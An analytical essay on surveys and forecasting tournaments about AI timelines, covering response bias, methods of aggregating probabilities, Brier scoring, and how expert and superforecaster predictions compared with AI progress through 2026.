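The 2023 survey's 15% response rate is, by itself, consistent with almost any views among the other 85%. Suppose respondents give HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 50%. The average across all researchers contacted would be 7.5% if every nonrespondent would have said 0%, and 92.5% if they would all have said 100%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires information about the people who didn't respond.

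Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who hadn't. People in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey had a response rate of 20% and a similar pattern, with too many academics and too few of the most cited researchers among its respondents.

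These imbalances matter only if the missing people hold different views. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they made up half of all researchers but only 42% of respondents, because fewer of them respond, correcting for this would make the average date earlier by 8% of 11 years, or less than a year. Respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on the dates they gave. The shortage of people from industry is more worrying, because those at the leading labs see new models before anyone else. However, Grace's team reports that most demographic differences had little influence on answers.

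However, public records don't show what people think about AI. A researcher who finds the subject silly may have much the same CV as one who finds it urgent. Grace added a link to the 2024 survey where people could say why they weren't taking part. Only twelve of the tens of thousands she contacted used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. She doubts that refusals of this kind are common enough to matter, but twelve responses are too few to confirm that.

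The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is larger and in some ways less selective. The team used an online preprint archive to list 165,226 authors in four AI-related fields, then invited 99,516 of them at random. The list includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey was started by 7,595 people and finished by 5,318. The team analysed answers from the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box.

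The response rates that Grace compares in the AI Impacts FAQ, 4% for this survey and 15% for ESPAI, are calculated differently. The 4% is the share of invited people whose answers the team analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered any question and excludes addresses that didn't work. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, based on the people who started. If only people who reached the end are counted, the rates are about 5% and 14%. ESPAI's rate is still two to three times as high, as one might expect, since only ESPAI paid its respondents.

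Having 4,260 respondents instead of 2,778 cuts random error by about a fifth, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place, and unlike Grace's team, they don't report a comparison with non-respondents.

O'Donovan's team deliberately didn't ask for forecasts, so we can't tell whether such a different sample would give the same date for HLMI. The nearest question was whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, with no definition of the term, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Those answers are compatible with almost any date.

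### Making one curve out of many

AI researchers disagree with each other more than they seem to realise. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, 15% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and another 15% put it at 95% or more. Yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

When answers are this far apart, the method of combining them matters. Suppose that $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives for the milestone by year $t$, and that there are $n$ respondents. ESPAI's papers use the mean of the probabilities:

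$$\text{mean}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Adamczewski, in his reanalysis for AI Impacts, prefers the median of the probabilities for each year:

$$\text{median}(t)=\operatorname{med}\{F_1(t),F_2(t),\dots,F_n(t)\}$$

He also considers a method with some theoretical appeal, the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), multiplies all the odds together, takes the $n$th root and turns the result back into a probability:

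$$G(t)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n},\qquad \text{combined}(t)=\frac{G(t)}{1+G(t)}$$

His example shows what difference this makes. Two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean barely changes, to 5.05%, although she now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. (With only two answers, the median is the same as the mean.)

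That is an improvement if the person who says 0.1% really knows something, but not if they are just overconfident. ESPAI's answers can't be combined this way without adjustment, because many respondents' curves are at 0% or 100% for any given year, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Adamczewski could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would depend heavily on which number he picked.

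Averaging years distorts the result even more than averaging probabilities. Among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. The mean is so high because the team records "never" as 100 million years.

Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median and also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two framings of one question. This changes the picture a great deal:

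| 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2110, a little before the published 2116.)

The pooled curve reaches a 20% chance 17 years later than the familiar HLMI curve and a 50% chance 26 years later, but an 80% chance seven years earlier. The move in the 50% year from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from the pooling, since Adamczewski notes that his methods give 50% years very similar to the published ones when he keeps HLMI and FAOL apart. Using the median mostly affects the ends of the curve, because it gives less influence to the minority who expect automation very soon and to those who expect it in many centuries or never. This makes the curve steeper, so it looks more confident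 even though the respondents are no more certain.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with another method. They took the median, across respondents, of each of the two numbers that define a person's gamma curve. The resulting curve was steeper than the mean curve and reached 50% in almost the same year.

The combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass exactly through all three of each person's answers. Some of the individual gamma fits are very poor, though. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred.

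He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. He has moderate confidence in the pooling, which he defends partly by arguing that readers don't see both dates anyway. Among the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 paper, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

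One objection to pooling is that nobody was asked the combined question, and averaging two incompatible answers doesn't show which is right. Adamczewski replies that ESPAI's papers already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are just as hard to reconcile, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the 2047 date. That seems right, but it also means that 2073 is no better a measure of what researchers believe than 2047. He concedes in a footnote that a purist might say "expert opinion is undefined or unstable".

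His most useful change may be to show the range of individual views around the combined curve. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60%. The published charts have a much narrower band, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the average answer. More respondents would narrow that band further but would not reduce the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

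### The smallest possible error

These gaps put a lower limit on how wrong the survey must be. Take the two framings of HLMI, with 50% years of 2040 and 2057. Call the best 50% year that anyone could give on the evidence available in 2023 $T$. Wherever $T$ lies,

$$|2040-T|+|2057-T|\ \ge\ 17$$

so at least one of the two answers is off by eight and a half years or more. If HLMI and FAOL are really the same milestone, the same reasoning gives an error of at least 34 years for one of them.

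The limit applies to the worse of the two answers, and a reader can't tell which is worse. It also doesn't account for mistakes that both groups make. If the best estimate in 2023 had been 2030, the answers to the two framings would have been 10 and 27 years too late, and the gap between them would still have been 17 years. New wording could make the answers agree and still leave both just as late.

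## Knowing the subject, forecasting skill and the record so far

Some forecasts about AI have now come due, including a few of ESPAI's, so it is possible to compare them with what happened.

The results also bear on who should make the forecasts. ESPAI selects researchers for their knowledge of AI, which doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting it. A seismologist can explain why a fault will slip but can't predict the year. Similarly, an AI researcher may understand exactly why today's models fail at a problem but have little idea how long they will keep failing. Extending measured trends and checking how long similar developments took can help with that estimate. Making many forecasts and seeing how they turn out also helps, but a one-off survey doesn't give respondents that feedback.

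### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing whether political experts can predict events. He recruited people from politics, universities, business and journalism, and had them forecast inside and outside their own fields. Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the usual summary of the result, "Experts are terrible forecasters", is only partly true.

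For each question, an expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One example from Collins is whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, counts 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* mentions more than 82,000 predictions. Both figures probably describe the same data, since each forecast consisted of three ratings.

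Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that experts forecast poorly, though better than other people and worse than simple algorithms. Specialists were hardly more accurate inside their own field than outside it. Some knowledge helped, but beyond a fairly modest level, more knowledge didn't improve accuracy. Style of thinking mattered more. "Foxes", who think flexibly and tentatively, significantly outperformed "hedgehogs", who apply a single theory to everything (Overcoming Bias, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*).

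Tetlock's findings may not apply directly to AI researchers, whose forecasts differ from the ones he studied in ways that could make them either more or less accurate. Elections and wars often depend on a few people's decisions and have no trend to extend. AI has many measured trends, so people who know them should have more of an advantage. Tetlock also scored individuals, whereas ESPAI publishes an average of many people's answers, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual answers. But his experts chose between three listed outcomes only a few years away. HLMI may be decades away, and nobody has seen anything like it before.

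### Scoring a probability

To compare forecasters, researchers need a score for answers like "9%". The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For $N$ yes-or-no questions it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

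In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, a group of superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. On this one question, the superforecasters' squared error was $(0.023-1)^2=0.95$ and the specialists' was $(0.086-1)^2=0.84$, where lower is better. If AI had failed, both errors would have been below 0.01, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

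Suppose an event has a true chance of $q$ and a forecaster says $p$. Over many such events, her average score would be

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p=q$, so she can't improve her score by exaggerating or playing safe. The second term is luck, which skill can't remove, so the Olympiad question is weak evidence by itself. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 tries.

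### Milestones in the researcher surveys

ESPAI's answers are harder to score, partly because the survey asks what a leading lab could achieve within a year, not what one has done. A task that no lab has demonstrated may still be feasible, because labs may not have tried it. A demonstration can therefore show that a predicted date was too late, but it is harder to show that one was too early.

The 2016 respondents still erred in both directions. They gave even odds to machines writing a good high-school history essay by 2026, and GPT-4 could do that in 2023. They expected machines to translate about as well as an amateur by 2024, which was roughly right. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and no robot could. Their forecast of 2027 for truck driving cannot be judged yet. The researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 expected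 many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the 2023 round gave at least even odds that, by 2028, AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch and could download and fine-tune a language model without help. This forecast now looks too late, at least for software. In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that one AI model could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours.

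The clearest miss is in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey round behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, researchers estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after the survey, instead of the nearly thirty years researchers had expected. ESPAI counts the milestone as met once AI is able to solve the problem within a year's effort, so AI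 must have met it some time before it finished the solution.

A 50% year of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers thought an early solution impossible. To get a rough idea of the chance they gave it, take the simplest gamma curve ($k=1$), which reaches 50% after 29.5 years if

$$F(t)=1-2^{-t/29.5}$$

After 21 months, or 1.75 years, this curve stands at 4%. The researchers' real curve may have started faster or slower, but an answer of around 4% would put them close to the superforecasters on the Olympiad. Their date had also moved in the wrong direction, since the 2023 round put the 50% year at about 2050. (Some or all of that shift could come from comparing an aggregate curve with a median answer.)

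Other groups weren't much better. On the LEAP panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2030, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 50%, and the least confident quarter gave 10% or less. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". In mid-2026, the median forecast of 17 people on the prediction site Metaculus was still December 2035. However, their question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which adds some delay.

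Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd thinks his own mistake was to expect a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many specialists seem to have expected the same gap, which was reasonable. But nobody had measured its size, so knowing a lot about current models didn't help much to predict when they would cross it.

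### Superforecasters and specialists since 2022

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by mid-2025. On four AI questions, both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened:

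| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists look clearly better, averaging 24.6% against 9.7%. This could suggest that knowing the subject helps in AI, unlike in politics.

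On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast. Perhaps the AI specialists knew more, or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to progress fast enough for optimistic forecasts to be closer. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

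Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the subject specialists were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report on the results, also describes the two expert groups as about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. General forecasting skill seems to have helped the superforecasters about as much as knowledge of the subject helped the specialists.

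Neither subject experts nor skilled forecasters, taken individually, beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. This is close to what Tetlock found decades earlier. Simple rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend line either.

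### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on a survey that the AI Digest website ran around the end of 2024. Its 421 respondents were mostly young people working in or near AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
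|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, but they came from people who already expected fast progress, so they don't show that AI researchers in general would have done as well. The near-perfect answer on FrontierMath also owes a lot to timing. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes how the survey was still open when OpenAI announced o3. Without the answers that arrived after the announcement, the median would have been below 24%, one of the worst misses in the table.

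The respondents did less well outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the question. But many respondents also underestimated growth, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting point. They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

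Respondents also answered three yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

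### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public underestimated AI progress even more. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. It scored 53% by the end of 2025.

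Todd blames part of his error on how benchmarks work. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but it is a doubling, and if progress is steadily exponential, the next doubling takes the score to 8%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will fall behind very quickly.

Another LEAP question concerned METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success at a given task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts success 80% of the time. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people three hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

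Most LEAP forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Todd says this happened in April, and other accounts say May, probably because some use the date a model was released and others the date it was measured. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* appeared on 7 April, and METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May. By either date, the panel's forecast was at least seven months too late.

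The measurement is less certain than the date. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the published 80% horizons might be about 20% too low.

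A larger error could go the other way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if METR's human testers were consistently slower or faster than typical experts, by about as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little under two doublings a year, correcting a horizon that was 2.3 times too long would move the three-hour mark from April to around the end of 2026, when the panel expected it. The panel still missed, because it was forecasting METR's published number, but the miss is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress than the benchmark results are. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

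Even people who follow this measure closely have underestimated how fast it would rise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), writing as a member of METR's staff, recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (with a range of roughly 15 to 40). By early March, a new model already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from five, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. According to the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", which will make later forecasts of this kind harder to settle.

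Revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected. LEAP's superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This matters because companies can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it is much harder to get customers to pay $100 billion for something useless. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies, however, was $225 billion by the end of the year, which looks too high.

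### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Someone who underestimated AI's abilities could easily have been right by accident, but this is one of the more important successes in the record because forecasters who expected faster progress, including Todd, made the same prediction.

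Company leaders usually erred in the other direction. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, all because their dates were too early. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was a much older prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

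Todd and the Ledger disagree less than it seems. A yes-or-no grade treats a forecast that came true three months late the same as one that is still far from true, while Todd's rule measures the delay. But the Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than the average. Hardly any of these predictions came with a probability, which a Brier score requires. Company leaders can see unreleased models but also benefit when investors expect fast progress, so their forecasts could be both well informed and biased.

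*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has also proved slightly too fast overall. Todd cites the project's own assessment that the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

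Some forecasters are overconfident, whether their estimates are too high or too low, and this can be detected before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, about how AI would rank in programming contests, Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges. At least half of the ranges will therefore miss the answer, when only a tenth should.

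### What the misses have in common

The record is weaker evidence against those who expected slow progress than it looks, because the misses aren't independent of each other. With unbiased forecasters and ten unrelated questions, all ten answers would come in faster than expected only once in 1,024 times, but this would happen half the time if a single surprise moved all ten.

AI forecasts are much closer to the second case. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two, and progress stayed fast. Better models then raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened the time horizon and brought in revenue, so one uncertain judgment about the trend made many of his forecasts wrong. One would expect Tetlock's foxes to split the difference in this way.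 A hedgehog who believed only in the newest trend line would have done better this time, but would have done badly on hydrogen.

Timing also makes the surveys look worse than they may be. In 2026, a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong only if the event happens early. If it is going to happen in 2080, nobody will know for decades. A fair test would cover all the researchers' forecasts, not just the famous early arrivals, and compare the probabilities they gave for the end of 2026 with how many of the items had happened by then. The Millennium problem is a bad miss by almost any standard, but readers who see only the mathematics forecasts will judge the researchers more harshly than readers who also see the laundry forecast.

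Most of the forecasting questions settled so far are about benchmarks, because benchmarks are easy to settle. A system can do well on well-defined problems with automatic marking and still struggle with work that is neither well defined nor automatically marked. Epoch AI points out that people can expect high benchmark scores and still have long timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects full automation to take decades, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects it much sooner. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure the ability to do real work, so if scores keep rising quickly, that won't show which of them is right.

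That forecasts were too slow over two years is therefore weak evidence that they are too slow over twenty. Someone can underestimate both next year's models and how much will remain to be done after them, and over a long enough period the second mistake could outweigh the first. The little direct evidence doesn't show that short-term accuracy is associated with any particular view of the long term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others but were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest about catastrophe by 2100.

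The tournament's next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

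## What forecasting panels and tournaments add to a survey

Forecasting panels, like almost everyone else, failed to predict much of the recent progress in AI, so a panel's forecast isn't automatically better than a survey's. But unlike the organisers of a one-off questionnaire, a panel's organisers can find out who was wrong and by how much, ask why, and give people a reason to do better next time.

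### What each feature is for

Two survey respondents may understand a milestone differently and both later claim they were right. Exact questions with rules for settling them leave less room for this. One of LEAP's questions is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, credibly reports a solution. If AI only helped, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. The drawback of such strict rules is that, even after AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the 2027 question could settle as no if the institute takes too long to report it.

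Good rules are also hard to write. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, dropped a question about AI in school lessons because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey of five or six questions, and its superforecasters spend 90. The institute shows them background information and past values so that they don't have to guess the current ones. This information can also mislead them. When panellists forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. The median expert forecast 18%. Someone who chose 18% because she expected a ninefold increase might have answered 36% if she had seen the later figure.

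Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they produced 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. Readers can therefore see when two people answer 30% for entirely different reasons. In some designs participants read each other's reasons, so a person who has overlooked a fact can learn it before her forecast is final. People may follow whoever is most senior or most confident, so some organisers keep everyone anonymous.

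Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. ESPAI's researchers had to work out indirectly that surveying a wider pool in 2023 didn't explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

Scoring and pay are meant to encourage effort and honesty. ESPAI's respondents in 2023 got the same $50 whatever they wrote, so they could use the form to express a hope or a worry at no cost. LEAP's panellists get a fixed fee and can also win prizes for accuracy. The institute uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, panellists give three numbers, chosen so that they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of the result being lower. If $q$ is the number for probability $\tau$ and $x$ is the result, the penalty is

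$$L_\tau(q,x)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x<q\end{cases}$$

For the 25% number, the penalty is 0.75 for every point too high and 0.25 for every point too low. If a forecaster raises that number by a point, her penalty grows by 0.75 if the result is lower and shrinks by 0.25 if it is higher. These effects balance when the result is lower a quarter of the time, so she can expect the smallest penalty by reporting her honest estimate. Murphy and colleagues, who designed the panel, acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could weaken this incentive, because someone who wants to finish first may do better with a bold forecast than with an honest one.

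### LEAP

The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. In the first three surveys, or waves, 339 experts took part: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. An expert who answers every survey earns $2,000 a year.

The institute picked prominent people whom a government might consult. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on its lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, which hardly changes the results. But it can only correct for characteristics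 it knows about, and it doesn't know what the people who declined think about AI.

In wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The definition, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has two parts:

- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
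- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same post describes the standard as "the top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile, so even exact definitions can slip in the retelling.)

The question resolves as yes once more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it does happen, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, under the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

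The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives this century, and their median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 ($0.8\times0.5$). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere around 2057.

That is ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, even though HLMI looks like the harder milestone because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel also answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, and progress was fast in that time. Careful questions and paid forecasters therefore haven't produced a date that fits easily with the survey's. Some of the gap may come from the need for a majority of panellists to agree, which could take a while, and some from ESPAI's assumption that science continues without major disruption.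 The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, although the institute found few significant differences between types of expert in the first three waves.

The institute's post gives no AGI date for the public, but it compares all three groups' forecasts for a nearer milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. Superforecasters gave AI a 50% chance of reaching this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The public was also less optimistic, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

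Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small rise in the averages, but not that so many individuals had changed their minds in opposite directions.

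### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the institute put much more effort into getting people to persuade each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in a four-stage process, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Participants could win prizes for good reasons as well as accuracy, so they had an incentive to help others forecast better.

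One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. After four months of argument, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI specialists' was 2046. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists, while AI specialists gave 46%. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

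Discussion reduced the spread of forecasts among superforecasters and increased it among AI specialists. On the date of the advanced system, the standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among specialists. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among specialists. Only nine specialists answered the first question and five the second, so one person could have caused most of the increase. The narrowing among superforecasters is more reliable, but it might reflect better information or a wish to agree.

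Superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers in a follow-up survey to the tournament. The 78 respondents gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Their median for the same event before 2100 was 3%, though it should have been at least as high because the period is 30 years longer. This shows that skilled forecasters can make the same kind of mistake as ESPAI's respondents when they work without prizes or teamwork. The tournament had both, so its own forecasts may not have had this fault.

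### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see how the others answered and why, without names, and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated 24 kinds of risk from AI, judging severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

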